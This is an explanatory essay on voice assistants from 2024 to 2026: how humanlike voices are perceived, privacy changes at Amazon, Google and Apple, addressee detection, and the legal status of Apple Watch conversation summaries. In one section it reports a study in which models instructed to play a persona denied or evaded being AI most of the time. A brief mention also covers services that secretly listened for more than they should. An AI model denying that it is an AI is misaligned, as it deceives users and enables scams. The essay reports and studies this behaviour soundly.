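Most of the evidence suggests that the voice assistants of 2024 to 2026 are less disturbing than the flat voices of the 2010s, although the uncanny valley, if it applies to voices, would predict the opposite. According to The Batch, raters who held matched conversations of five to ten minutes with GPT-Live and Advanced Voice Mode preferred GPT-Live about 76 per cent of the time. OpenAI ran that comparison itself, and only against its own older product.

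People can also prefer a voice and still find it a little eerie. Since 2023, researchers have had a scale for how creepy a voice assistant seems, but creepiness was not among the trial's main measures. Participants did spend the most time with the most expressive voice, so it probably did not repel them.

The engaging voice sounded happier and got people to say more about their lives and thoughts, but people expressed about as much feeling with either voice. On ChatGPT itself, conversations were slightly more emotional with the old chain of three models, which sounded less natural, than with Advanced Voice Mode. That may be because users were not yet used to the newer feature.

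Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) review research on the ethics of humanlike AI and report similarly mixed results for chatbots in general. Humanlike cues can increase satisfaction and trust, but in some settings they seem uncanny, make angry customers angrier or frustrate experienced users. The review cites Klein's 2025 meta-analysis of experiments with text chatbots, in which such cues made people's social responses slightly more positive on average.

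*From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot without a voice. It let 60 people adjust the chatbot's personality during a conversation, using sliders for traits such as vibrancy and neuroticism. Participants saw the chatbot as more human and trusted it more. They also valued being in control, which may account for some of the trust.

In the other experiment, *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write with an AI editor that came in three versions. The most machinelike made suggestions only on request. Another made them while the person was writing. The most humanlike also had a visible cursor that wandered through the text, highlighted words and typed its suggestions letter by letter. When people could see the cursor, they better understood what the editor was trying to do, but they also felt watched and judged.

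Both versions that made suggestions during writing read the draft as people typed it, so the cursor only made the reading visible. If the result carries over to speech, the "mhmm" that shows GPT-Live is following might make some users feel cared for and others feel overheard. GPT-Live needs testing for this, since its raters judged how pleasant and natural the conversations were, which is different from whether users feel watched.

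Most people seem to like a smoother voice, so a more humanlike assistant is not necessarily more unsettling. People are more likely to feel uneasy when an assistant seems to be paying attention, particularly when nobody has asked it to, as when an Echo interrupts a conversation.

### The case for a natural voice

People use ChatGPT's voice to practise languages, tell bedtime stories, get help while their hands are busy, or chat on the way to work. All of these are easier with an assistant that keeps up with the conversation.

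Accessibility is the strongest argument for improving a voice assistant's timing. A blind person, or someone who cannot use a keyboard, benefits from any voice that is easy to understand, even one that sounds like a machine. But a turn detector that treats silence as the end of a sentence works badly for people who speak slowly, stammer or need time to find a word. A system that waits should be much more usable for them. Assistants also need to understand different accents. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 English-speaking voices from a wide range of countries and found its answers only marginally worse than with the company's own synthetic voices.

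A warm manner may make an assistant easier to approach. Ferrario and colleagues mention people who find formal interfaces intimidating. They found that most of the ethical literature focuses on risks, though some researchers argue that humanlike chatbots can support users' autonomy or help them recover from trauma.

The trial gives some support to the argument from comfort. Among people who already had high scores for dependence after the first week, those with the engaging voice finished with lower scores than those who typed. The tendency of high scores to fall on their own doesn't explain the difference, because it would affect both groups.

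These findings complicate the obvious remedy of making voices less human. Heavy users did worse with the neutral voice, the closest the trial came to a restrained assistant. OpenAI's instructions had changed what that voice said as well as how it sounded. It responded with empathy in 29 per cent of its messages, compared with 43 per cent for the engaging voice and 47 per cent for text, and it more often failed to offer support. The trial therefore tested a cold manner in a human-sounding voice, but not an obviously artificial voice, which might be both kind and hard to mistake for a person.

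Designers can also remove humanlike wording. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) collects ways of rewriting a chatbot's replies, such as dropping "I", avoiding verbs like "think", and cutting any suggestion that the system has a body or a past. This is hard to do well. In one example, a chatbot claimed to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012, and the rewritten reply began, "I was a young AI from 08-12", which sounds less human but is still false.

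### Saying "I am an AI"

Smart speaker owners know they are talking to a machine, but people who answer the phone may not. Companies can now connect realistic voice models to phone lines, where there is no screen to show a label saying the voice is artificial. Criminals have also used cloned voices to pose as relatives in fake kidnappings.

*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes as a minimum standard that an AI should say it is an AI whenever a user directly asks. The rule covers "Are you a human?" but not "Are you my girlfriend?", because an AI can play a girlfriend without denying that it is an AI. People who enjoy role-play would not have to sit through reminders, and anyone in doubt could find out by asking.

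The researchers tested whether current models meet this standard. They wrote 20 versions of the question and 35 sets of background instructions, the text a company gives a model before any user speaks to it. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 tests per text model. For voice models, they asked each question in six synthetic voices, for a total of 42,000 tests per model. They counted evasive answers, such as "Nah, I don't really 'identify' as anything", as failures.

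| Background instructions | How often text models disclosed that they were AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Nearly always for most models, much less often for one from the company Hume |
| Play a named person, such as a 20-year-old called Jane | Under half the time for most models |
| Play that person and never break character | Less often still |
| Play that person and never admit to being an AI | Less than 1.5% of the time for every model |

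The second row is the most worrying for everyday use, because giving an assistant a name and a personality is ordinary product design, and a company could do it without meaning to deceive anyone. Models instructed to "Always disclose you are AI when asked" still did so less than a quarter of the time when they were also told to hide their identity.

Speech did not consistently make models less likely to admit to being an AI. GPT-4o admitted it more often in speech than in text, while Hume's model did so more often in some cases and less often in others. The researchers tested only these two models in speech, asking a single question in English each time, with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own, though the researchers checked a sample against human judgements.

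They suggest building the rule into training, so that companies using a model can change its name and style but not its honesty about being a machine. A separate filter could catch questions about identity and correct evasive answers. They considered a universal safe word that would force any AI to reveal itself, but decided that many people would never learn it and that attackers would know which phrase to disable.

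All of this depends on people thinking to ask, and a parent who hears a child's voice begging for help probably won't. Disclosure also prevents only deception. Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a program and still wanted privacy with it. Stein and Ohler's participants found the same conversation eerier when they believed autonomous AIs were having it. An honest answer may therefore make some callers more uneasy, though with good reason.

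Another option is to mark the audio itself. Since 31 July 2026, supported audio from GPT-Live has carried a watermark, a hidden signal that OpenAI's checking tool can detect. This helps someone who has a file to examine but does little for a person in the middle of a call, because reliable detection in live audio is still unsolved, according to Gausen and colleagues.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Gausen and colleagues criticise the law for giving little guidance on what reliable disclosure means in a live conversation.

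The exception for obvious cases probably covers a speaker on a kitchen counter that answers to "Alexa", but it is much harder to apply to a natural voice on a customer service line. The duty also covers only people who interact with the system, so it does not protect a dinner guest whose conversation reaches the microphone but who never speaks to the assistant.

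## Beyond the wake word, 2025 and 2026

An assistant built for conversation works better if users don't have to keep repeating its name. In 2025 and 2026, Amazon and Google both made the wake word less necessary. Amazon also withdrew the one setting that let some customers talk to Alexa without sending the company recordings of their voices.

### The end of "Do Not Send Voice Recordings"

In March 2025 Amazon emailed some Echo owners that the setting "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" would stop working on 28 March, when Alexa+ was about to launch. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* (2025) reports that only the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15 had ever offered it, and only to customers in the United States who used Alexa in English. SecurityWeek reported that, according to Amazon, less than 0.03 per cent of customers used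 it.

TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests* explains that, with the setting on, the Echo transcribed the request itself, deleted the audio and sent the text to Amazon, whose servers worked out the answer. The setting therefore did less than its critics assumed, since Amazon still learned what people had asked for. But Amazon did not receive their voices, which can reveal a speaker's identity, age or health.

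Amazon moved these customers to the "Don't save recordings" setting. Their Echos now send audio to Amazon, which promises to delete it after processing the request but keeps the transcript for 30 days. Amazon also deleted their saved recordings and turned off voice ID, its name for Alexa's voice profiles.

Anyone who refuses storage therefore also gives up the features that depend on voice ID, such as personalised reminders and music. Families also lose a safeguard. According to Amazon, Alexa can no longer recognise a child and switch to its children's version, so a parent has to turn on that version for everyone who uses the speaker.

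Amazon said it withdrew the setting because its new generative AI features rely on the processing power of its servers. Alexa+ does, because its models are far too large to run on a smart speaker. But the old setting already sent the text of requests to the servers, and a language model can work from text. Sending the audio does have benefits. Servers can run larger speech recognition models, which make fewer mistakes, and TechRadar suggests that Alexa+ may need the user's tone of voice to understand what they want. Neither benefit justified withdrawing the setting from people who were happy with the old Alexa.

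The critics' best point was that the change applied even to people who didn't want Alexa+, as Popular Science stressed in *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*. An Echo user quoted by WFTV complained of having "zero interest in the enhanced Alexa" and no way to opt out. Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, added that some security-conscious customers may have bought these models because of the setting.

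Echos still listened for the wake word on the device, and nearly all of them had always sent the request that followed it to Amazon. A critical blog post quoted in beSpacific's *Amazon annihilates Alexa privacy settings, turns on continuous, nonconsensual audio uploading* wrongly said that every Echo would start uploading all the audio it captured.

Amazon's more practical defence was that it was focusing on the privacy controls customers used most. The 0.03 per cent figure appears to count all customers, most of whom could not have used the setting. If one in ten owned an eligible Echo, the share among those with the choice could have been as high as 0.3 per cent, still tiny. But low use may also mean people did not know about the setting. In the 2019 survey by Malkin and colleagues, more than half of owners did not know they could view their own history.

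Few people lost anything in the 28 March change, but it removed a useful protection. Customers who had chosen not to send audio had not needed to trust Amazon to delete it.

### What the assistants keep

| | Alexa+ | Gemini for Home | Siri (terms of February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by default | Recordings and transcripts | Queries, for 18 months | Transcripts, for up to two years under a random identifier |
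| Strictest choice | No recordings, but transcripts for 30 days | Turn off the history | None listed for transcripts, short of turning off Siri |
| Used to improve AI models | Yes | Yes, while the history is on | Yes, including transcripts |

Google is replacing Google Assistant on its smart speakers with Gemini for Home. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, the default 18-month retention period applies when the speaker recognises the user's voice and the user's history is on.

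According to Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off*, only Apple employees review the recordings of users who opt in, whereas contractors heard recordings in 2019. Apple's terms in the table predate Siri AI, which also keeps a history for the user's benefit. Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything* describes how a reviewer of the test version found a chronological list of past questions synced across all their devices. Users can set the list to delete automatically. It may matter more than anything on Apple's servers to someone who shares a computer with a partner.

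When a customer deletes a conversation with Alexa+, Amazon may still keep information the customer provided, records of what Alexa did in response and any models already trained on the data. Amazon may also pass relevant details from earlier conversations to the outside companies that make skills. In Amazon's example, someone asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, and Alexa gives the skill details of earlier discussions about snorkelling gear and beach destinations. Amazon presents this as a convenience, but customers may not expect a music company to receive details of those discussions.

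### Ten more seconds of listening

Joining Alexa+ turns on Follow-Up Mode. Google lets households choose whether to use its version, Continued Conversation. The feature came to Gemini for Home on 21 April 2026, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps its ears open for 'Continued Conversations' in Google Home*. After each answer, the speaker listens for another request for about 10 seconds. Gemini Live, a subscription mode for longer conversations, listens for up to 15 seconds.

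Under Google Assistant, people turned on Continued Conversation only for themselves, and it worked only if the speaker recognised their voice. In Gemini for Home, according to Google, one administrator turns it on for the whole household and every speaker in it. Google's *Make chats more natural and efficient with Continued Conversation* presents the fact that guests can now use the feature as an improvement. A guest may enjoy not having to repeat "Hey Google", but the microphone also stays open after other people's questions, and the guest had no say in turning the feature on.

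Google says its new software is better at telling commands from household chatter, but gives no figures. It tells users on its help page that they can start talking to someone else and the assistant will detect that the conversation is over. Amazon admits that Alexa may treat a remark to someone else as another request.

### How software judges who is being addressed

Addressee detection, the task of determining whether speech is meant for the device, often can't rely on the words alone. "Do it again" could be a request to a smart speaker or a remark to a child on a swing.

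Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, describe software that makes this judgement on the device, before any transcription. They work for Attention Labs, a company developing the system. It uses three kinds of cue, plus a fourth if the device has a camera:

- **Direction.** Two or more microphones locate the main speaker and suppress sound from elsewhere, such as a television.
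- **Manner of speaking.** People tend to talk to machines more loudly and slowly than to each other, and at a higher pitch.
- **The last eight seconds.** An unclear remark is more likely to be a request if the same person has just been talking to the device.
- **Gaze and posture.** People often look at what they are talking to.

Some Echo Shows already let a user interrupt Alexa without the wake word when the camera detects that the user is facing the screen.

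The system multiplies the cues. A classifier gives each utterance a score, c, for how much it sounds like speech to a device. A second model gives the recent conversation a weight, α, between 0 and 1, and the system passes on the utterance only if α × c is at least 0.70. Suppose "do it again" scores 0.8. Just after a request, α might be 0.95, and the product of 0.76 is enough. In the middle of a family conversation, α might be 0.4, which gives 0.32, and the device discards the audio. Since α can't exceed 1, an utterance that scores below 0.70 is never passed on, whatever the context.

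Context from the recent conversation was the most important cue. Kim and colleagues measured performance as F1, which combines the share of captures that were genuine requests with the share of genuine requests captured. The version with a camera scored 0.95, but this fell to 0.81 without the direction cue, 0.74 without the classifier and 0.57 without the recent conversation. They had deliberately filled the test recordings with ambiguous remarks, so context may matter less in everyday use.

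Relying on context can also lead the system to mistake a remark to someone else for a request, such as when a person asks the device for something and then turns to a friend and says "do it again".

### Why a good detector can still be wrong half the time

Using microphones alone, 89 per cent of the speech the system captured was meant for the device (a precision of 0.89), and the system caught 83 per cent of genuine requests (a recall of 0.83). With a camera, precision was 0.97 and recall was 0.93. Kim and colleagues also report a false-trigger rate of 2.1 per cent, rising to 7.8 per cent with a television on.

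The false-trigger rate is the share of speech not meant for the device that it captures anyway, whereas precision is the share of captured speech that was meant for it. People talk to each other far more than to a device, so even with a low false-trigger rate it can capture more conversation than requests.

Suppose a household says 1,000 things a day near the device, 30 of them to it. Without a camera, the device has a recall of 0.83, so it captures about 25 of the 30 requests. It also captures 3.8 per cent of speech between people, or about 37 of the other 970 utterances (970 × 0.038). About 60 per cent of its captures are therefore unintended. With a camera, the false-trigger rate is 2.1 per cent. The table takes recall and false-trigger rate from the same version of the system.

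| Version | Unintended captures a day | Genuine captures a day | Unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a camera | 20 | 28 | 42% |
| With a camera, television on | 76 | 28 | 73% |
| Microphones only | 37 | 25 | 60% |

The precision of 0.89 looks so much better partly because about 12 per cent of the speech in the test was addressed to the device, compared with 3 per cent in this household. Even at 12 per cent, a recall of 0.83 and a false-trigger rate of 3.8 per cent would give a precision of only about 0.75. Kim and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly, because they averaged precision over sessions but pooled errors across them. The pooled errors are the better guide for a household.

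By these figures, a device that relied on addressee detection alone would make 20 or more mistakes a day, compared with Amazon's estimate of one to three a month with the wake word. The company also ran the test itself, on private recordings almost all in English, and Kim and colleagues call the results "indicative rather than established".

They also suggest keeping the wake word for the first request and using addressee detection only for follow-ups, which is roughly how Continued Conversation works. If each of the household's 30 daily requests opens the microphone for ten seconds, it is open for five minutes a day. If the other 970 remarks are spread evenly over ten hours, about 8 would fall within those five minutes. At a false-trigger rate of 3.8 per cent, the assistant would capture one of them about every three days. It would probably capture more, because people often discuss an answer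 as soon as they hear it. Still, most of the protection comes from the microphone being closed the rest of the time, and only a little from addressee detection.

### Catching mistakes after transcription

Saraswat and colleagues' Samsung software, which looks for the wake-word detector's mistakes after transcription, also learns from how people react. If the user says "stop" or "I didn't ask you", or ignores the answer, the software treats the activation as probably accidental. If the user repeats a request, the software infers that it wrongly dismissed the first one. It stores a description of the circumstances, such as the background noise and the speed of the speech, and gives it to a language model when it detects similar speech. It keeps no audio or transcripts for this purpose.

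When the software needed 90 per cent confidence to dismiss an activation, learning raised the share of accidental activations it caught from 25 to 41 per cent and cut the share of genuine but noisy or unclear requests it wrongly dismissed from 11 to 7 per cent. At 85 per cent confidence, however, learning reduced the share of accidental activations it caught from 55 to 43 per cent.

The paper's main figure, a 54 per cent reduction in errors, comes from only 180 interactions, all of which the original software had got wrong. Any correct answer therefore counts as an improvement, and the sample can't reveal new mistakes on interactions the software used to get right. The broader results are probably inflated because they include some interactions that the system had learned from.

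Silence is also an ambiguous signal, as Saraswat and colleagues acknowledge, because a user who says nothing may be satisfied. The system acts only after transcription, so, like cloud verification, it can prevent startling replies but does not reduce the audio the assistant captures. In a household with this software, a television drama would trigger fewer replies, but the assistant would still capture the dialogue.

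### Permission to listen

An assistant without a wake word could also offer help that nobody had asked for, such as suggesting a restaurant to two people discussing dinner. In 2019 Madiha Tabassum and colleagues, including Malkin, asked 178 people what they would expect from such a device and whether they would share conversations with it (*Investigating Users' Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants*). Most of the services they imagined were already available on command from existing assistants. Participants were more willing to share a conversation if they didn't consider it sensitive, if they saw a benefit in the service and were comfortable with it, and if they already owned a smart speaker.

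Permission is difficult to design because whether a conversation is sensitive depends on what people say in it. The device can't determine that before listening, and the speakers may not know it when they start talking.

One answer is to let the assistant listen first and ask permission before using what it heard. Malkin, David Wagner and Serge Egelman tested this in *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (2022). They invited 23 pairs of people to talk while an assistant, secretly operated by a researcher, made suggestions and asked permission to use what it had heard. Most participants liked the idea of the device despite its constant listening, and they wanted control over their data. But they generally cared more about not being interrupted than about deciding exactly what it could hear. Asking for permission also interrupts people unprompted, which is the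 behaviour that makes a smart speaker seem most like an eavesdropper.

Another answer is to test an assistant before letting it into the home. In a second study the same year, the three researchers let 200 people give sample conversations to an always-listening service and see which ones it would have captured. Some of the services secretly listened for more than they should. Individuals caught between 7.5 and 75 per cent of these, depending on the kind of deception, while groups did very well when the researchers combined their findings. The researchers suggested that app stores could offer such tests, so that households would not have to detect services that listen for too much on their own.

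## Watches and pendants that summarise conversation, 2026

In 2019, Tabassum and colleagues asked people to imagine an assistant that listened to everything. On 9 September 2026, Apple announced something close to that for the Apple Watch, the most popular wearable on the market. The Series 12 and Ultra 4 have a feature called Siri Recap, which writes notes throughout the day on the conversations around the wearer. Another feature, Live Rewind, shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text.

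Siri Recap uses ambient listening, which means it processes nearby speech over long periods without a request for each conversation. It needs no wake word, so the idea of an accidental activation hardly applies. A watch that summarises a couple's argument is working as intended, unlike an Echo that sends the argument to Amazon by mistake.

Developers received both features on 3 November, in the first beta of the watch's new software, according to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026). They were still in beta in early December, and Apple had not set a firm date for a wider release.

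### From the wrist to Apple's servers and back

With Siri Recap on, a small model on the watch's chip checks whether people nearby are talking, without transcribing anything. According to Apple's privacy paper, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch's new Audio Intelligence features work*, when the model detects a conversation, the sound goes into an audio buffer inside the Secure Exclave, an isolated part of the chip that apps and the watch's operating system cannot read.

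The Secure Exclave encrypts the sound and sends it to a matching compartment in the wearer's iPhone. Apple says the phone decrypts the sound there, transcribes it and condenses the transcript to less than half its length. It removes filler words, repetition and anything that suggests the tone of the conversation, and deletes the audio. The phone then encrypts the condensed text and sends it to Private Cloud Compute with some contextual information. Models on those servers write a title, a summary and key points, which the servers send back to the phone and watch.

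"Less than half" of the words spoken is a loose limit. An hour of talk at 130 words a minute comes to 7,800 words, so the phone could send almost 3,900, enough to follow a conversation closely. The short, vague notes that the wearer reads come from the next step. The privacy of the longer text depends on Apple's promise that its servers store nothing.

Live Rewind works more simply. The watch keeps the last 15 seconds of sound, or roughly 32 words, in the same protected buffer and constantly overwrites it. An Echo does this too, but with only about one second of sound. When the wearer double-presses the crown, the watch and phone transcribe those 15 seconds.

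| | Siri Recap | Live Rewind |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Nearby speech, whenever the feature is on | A double press of the crown |
| What the wearer gets | A short summary | A word-for-word transcript |
| What goes to Apple's servers | A condensed transcript | Nothing, unless the wearer saves the text or asks Siri about it |
| How long the text lasts | Up to 7 days with automatic deletion, longer if saved | About 30 seconds after the display dims, unless saved |
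| Signal to people nearby | None | A chime, an animation and a microphone symbol |

Apple's support page is ambiguous about deletion. According to one heading, data disappears "if you take no action", but the text below it says that summaries "can be set to" delete themselves. The difference matters because few owners of smart speakers ever changed their settings.

### The limits Apple sets

Both features are off until the wearer turns them on. The wearer can restrict Siri Recap to certain hours or places, such as work, and the watch notifies the wearer when a schedule starts or stops it. Siri Recap pauses while the wearer listens to something through paired headphones or uses noise cancellation on Apple's earphones.

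Apple also tries to limit what the summaries reveal by filtering out financial data, government ID numbers and some other personal details, though it warns that the filter may miss some. The summaries don't identify speakers or even label them "Speaker A" and "Speaker B", but they may include names mentioned in the conversation.

Nobody under 18 can use either feature. That rule covers only the wearer, so a parent's watch can still summarise what a child says at dinner.

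Neither feature will be available in the European Union at first. Both need Siri AI, which Apple has held back from iPhones there, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, rather than Europe's privacy law. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life* reports Apple's argument that the act would force it to give rival assistants the same deep access to users' data. If that dispute is settled, the features could arrive in Europe without any decision about bystanders.

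### What testers heard back

Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, wore an Apple Watch Series 12 over the Thanksgiving weekend with Siri Recap set to listen all day. The first example in Cox (2026), *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, is a chat with a barista who did not know the watch was listening. About ten minutes later, a summary appeared that included the barista's trick for buying a video game cheaply.

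Cox then sat in a corner typing while the watch summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, including their holiday plans and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. Cox hadn't consciously heard any of it. At home, the watch summarised a therapy session Cox's partner was having and parts of a phone call the partner took in another room.

According to Apple's documentation, Siri Recap uses the length and clarity of speech to favour conversations the wearer is taking part in over those of passers-by. But Apple also says that in an otherwise quiet room, it will summarise a lecturer the wearer is listening to. A barista talking across a quiet café while the wearer types may sound much the same as that lecturer. If length and clarity are the main cues, the software has little basis for leaving out the barista when the wearer is silent.

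Natalie Lung of Bloomberg had a similar experience during a week in an open-plan office. According to Bergmann's *Siri Recap im Alltagstest* (2026), the watch summarised colleagues' conversations that Lung had no part in, and Lung discovered this only later in the Siri app.

The summaries were also unreliable. A CNN reporter tested Siri Recap for weeks, and IT Brief New Zealand republished her account, *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026). One summary of a private talk with her husband got a key health detail wrong. Another placed her at a music trivia event instead of a karaoke party. When a friend described an acquaintance who was helping to produce a musical in Los Angeles, the summary named the reporter as the producer. Dialogue from television or video games appeared in the same form as real conversation.

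The mistake about the musical shows a drawback of not identifying speakers. Leaving out who said what makes a summary less useful for quoting a particular person and makes it easy to attribute a statement to the wrong one. In Lung's test, a single note combined short conversations with several colleagues without showing which colleague had said what. A reader who knows the wearer's friends may try to guess who spoke and get it wrong.

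Deleting the audio has a similar drawback, since it makes a summary's accuracy harder to check, as TechSpot notes. Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026) reports that Cox's partner said the summary of the therapy session was inaccurate. Nobody could play back the audio to settle such a disagreement. Apple's app warns that recaps may misstate what people said, but the wearer can export one to another app.

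Siri Recap sometimes helped. It reminded the CNN reporter of a musician she had recommended to a friend and of a detail for a story, and a colleague who missed a meeting found the summary a good overview. But it was often too vague. One note about family plans recorded only that someone had given reassurance that there would be enough food. When Lung tried it on Apple's investor call, it produced 16 bullet points but left out the company's folding iPhone and the supply shortages that came up several times. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026), based on two weeks of use, concluded that the privacy safeguards limited its usefulness.

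These are the experiences of a few journalists with unfinished software. Nobody counted how many nearby conversations the watch ignored, so the tests cannot show how often it captures strangers. Cox also deliberately chose the most intrusive setting. But the tests do show that the watch can capture people the wearer isn't talking to, even from another room, and that the wearer may not notice until later.

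### Bee and other recorders

Apple was late to this market. Amazon owns Bee, a wristband that costs about $50 and logs conversations. In Lung's comparison, Bee's account of a conversation was much more detailed than Siri Recap's. In *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)*, Klosowski (2026) writes that Bee can record and transcribe everything. Klosowski works on privacy and security at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. Other companies sell pendants, rings and clip-on recorders such as the Plaud NotePin S, which the CNN reporter had also tested.

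People don't need a special device to summarise their conversations. Cox describes technology workers in the San Francisco area who use apps such as Granola to summarise meetings, evenings in bars and dates. The New York Times wrote about a man in finance who left his phone face down on the table during dates and gave the transcripts to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

A full transcript is worse for bystanders than a vague summary because it preserves their wording and can be searched years later for a remark that seemed trivial at the time. By that measure, Siri Recap is the mildest of these products, and the CNN reporter found it much less intrusive than Bee or the Plaud device.

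The reporter usually asked for consent before using Bee or recording an interview, but found Siri Recap harder to explain because it produces neither a recording nor a transcript. It also stays on until the wearer turns it off, so the reporter accidentally captured private conversations. Recording accessories and smart glasses generally show a light, which people nearby can easily miss, but the watch shows them no sign that the feature is on.

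A device that keeps less may therefore get less consent. Someone who starts a recorder can mention it then, and other people understand what they are agreeing to when they hear the word "recording". Someone who turned on a schedule weeks ago has no such moment to mention it and no equally clear word for what the device does.

### "No recording exists"

Apple says that the watch never creates a recording that anyone could share or hand over. This addresses much of what alarmed people in 2019. Contractors can't listen to a clip of a bedroom conversation if the phone has already deleted the sound, and Apple says it can't read the stored summaries because it doesn't hold the keys. Criticism such as *New Apple Watches have ears* mostly accepts that the engineering is serious. *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026), by a specialist in extracting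 data from Apple's devices, praises the engineering but says part of the problem is one that "no chip design can fix".

Encryption protects the summary from Apple and from hackers, but the wearer can still read what other people said. The person most likely to misuse a remark is often someone who was nearby when it was made, such as a colleague, a landlord or a former partner. Apple's guidance is to "consider those around you" where conversations might be private.

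Whittaker (2026), in *Watch what you say*, notes that Apple has not explained how people can opt out of its customers' use of the features. Klosowski told Whittaker that companies increasingly treat privacy as a personal responsibility, but that it also relies on social contracts. In his own article, Klosowski argues that the owner's choices now affect strangers, colleagues, family and friends.

Apple could reply that people have always repeated what they hear. Anyone can legally write down what a barista said after leaving a café. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) presents the summaries as a deliberate alternative to gadgets that record entire conversations. The summaries may also help people with poor memory, and Live Rewind could spare someone who is hard of hearing from asking a friend to repeat a sentence.

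The comparison with memory works for Cox's chat with the barista, which Cox could have written down, but not for the conversations at the other end of the café, which Cox had paid no attention to and could not have remembered. The comparison also fails because the scale is different. Em, a privacy technologist whom Whittaker interviewed, accepts that anybody can take notes but says this technology "normalizes it happening at all time and in every context".

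A few wearers can affect many conversations. Suppose 1 per cent of people have such a feature running and 20 people are within earshot in a café. If wearers are spread at random, the chance that at least one of the 20 is capturing speech is 18 per cent (1 − 0.99^20). If 5 per cent of people have it running, the chance is 64 per cent. The 1 and 5 per cent figures are hypothetical, and only some of the more than 280 million watches Apple has shipped can run the features. But the calculation shows why people might start to watch what they say long before most of them own such a device. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, compared the effect to worrying that anybody might be "wearing a wire".

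A signal would limit that worry to the times when a device was actually listening, and it would let people object. Live Rewind already plays a chime, although Bot Mutiny reports that Cox found it too quiet for people to notice during a conversation. A chime before every Siri Recap would be maddening, and a sleeve would often cover a light on the watch. These are real obstacles, but other makers of recording devices have accepted a visible light, and Apple's argument that it isn't making a recording does not give bystanders less reason to want to know when a device is listening.

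### All-party consent without a recording

Apple's claim also matters legally, because a feature that keeps no audio might fall outside a state law that forbade only recording. Lauren Weinstein, who runs the PRIVACY Forum mailing list, pointed out on the day of the announcement that all-party consent laws usually cover eavesdropping as well. Someone who listens through a hidden microphone and takes notes may well have eavesdropped without recording anything. Weinstein (2026), in *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio*, adds that the word "legal" does not appear in Apple's privacy paper.

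A court could also decide that the watch does record, because the phone transcribes speech, shortens the transcript and sends the result to a server. These steps capture the content of what people said, even though the sound soon disappears. No court has yet ruled on Siri Recap.

If a summary does count as recording or eavesdropping, the outcome depends on who agreed to it and how private the conversation was, as Cox's examples show.

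| Conversation | Where one participant's consent is enough | Where everyone must consent |
|---|---|---|
| Cox talks to the barista | Probably lawful, because Cox agreed | Needs the barista's consent too, if the talk was private |
| The barista talks to other customers | No participant agreed, but talk that strangers can overhear may not be protected | The same |
| The partner talks to a therapist | No participant agreed, and the talk was clearly private | The same |

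The last two rows are a problem anywhere in the country, because even one-party consent requires one participant to agree. Most discussion of the watch has been about states that require everyone in the conversation to consent.

Intention matters as well. Amazon can argue in the Seattle case that it never meant its speakers to capture the plaintiffs' conversations. A watch owner has turned on a feature designed to capture conversation, but may not have meant to capture one in the next room. Owners will find it harder to defend themselves this way as reports like Cox's spread, because it will be less believable that they didn't know.

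The wearer might end up in court instead of the company. AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026) concludes that owners are responsible for complying with state wiretap laws. If a Californian court treated a summary as illegal eavesdropping, a customer wearing the watch in a coffee shop could face the state's $5,000 penalty. *New Apple Watches have ears* (2026) suggests, not entirely seriously, that Apple should indemnify everyone who buys one.

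So far one state, New Hampshire, has confirmed that it is examining the features. Its Department of Justice told Cox that the department's Data Privacy Unit "is actively reviewing this matter" and had been in contact with Apple about how the technology might fit the state's law. Cox published the statement on 7 December in *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features* (2026). Despite the plural in the headline, Illinois only invited affected consumers to file complaints, and California did not respond. Apple gave 404 Media no statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Hampshire DOJ Reviews Apple Watch Live Rewind and Siri Recap* (2026).

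A review is an early step, and the department has not accused Apple of breaking the law. It declined to say more. Legislators may act separately. Ilana Beller of the consumer group Public Citizen told a meeting of around 80 state lawmakers and staff about the watch, and Weinstein wrote in September that California was considering a law on wearable devices.

### CONCORD, which captures only the wearer

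Apple's design captures everyone's speech and is then meant to make the result less sensitive. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, 2026) proposes CONCORD, a system from Stony Brook University and Microsoft Research that captures only the speech of the person who agreed.

The device compares each stretch of speech with the owner's voice and keeps only what matches, which leaves it with one side of the conversation. If Alice suggests meeting at 8 AM and Bob answers "Okay, see you there", Bob's assistant has only Bob's answer. CONCORD then tries to fill the gap in three steps.

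1. It uses Bob's earlier remarks, location and calendar to work out what words such as "there" or "tomorrow" refer to.
2. It looks for missing details that Bob would need in order to act. A medicine, for example, needs a name, a dose and a frequency.
3. It sends a short query for those details to Alice's assistant, which decides whether to answer.

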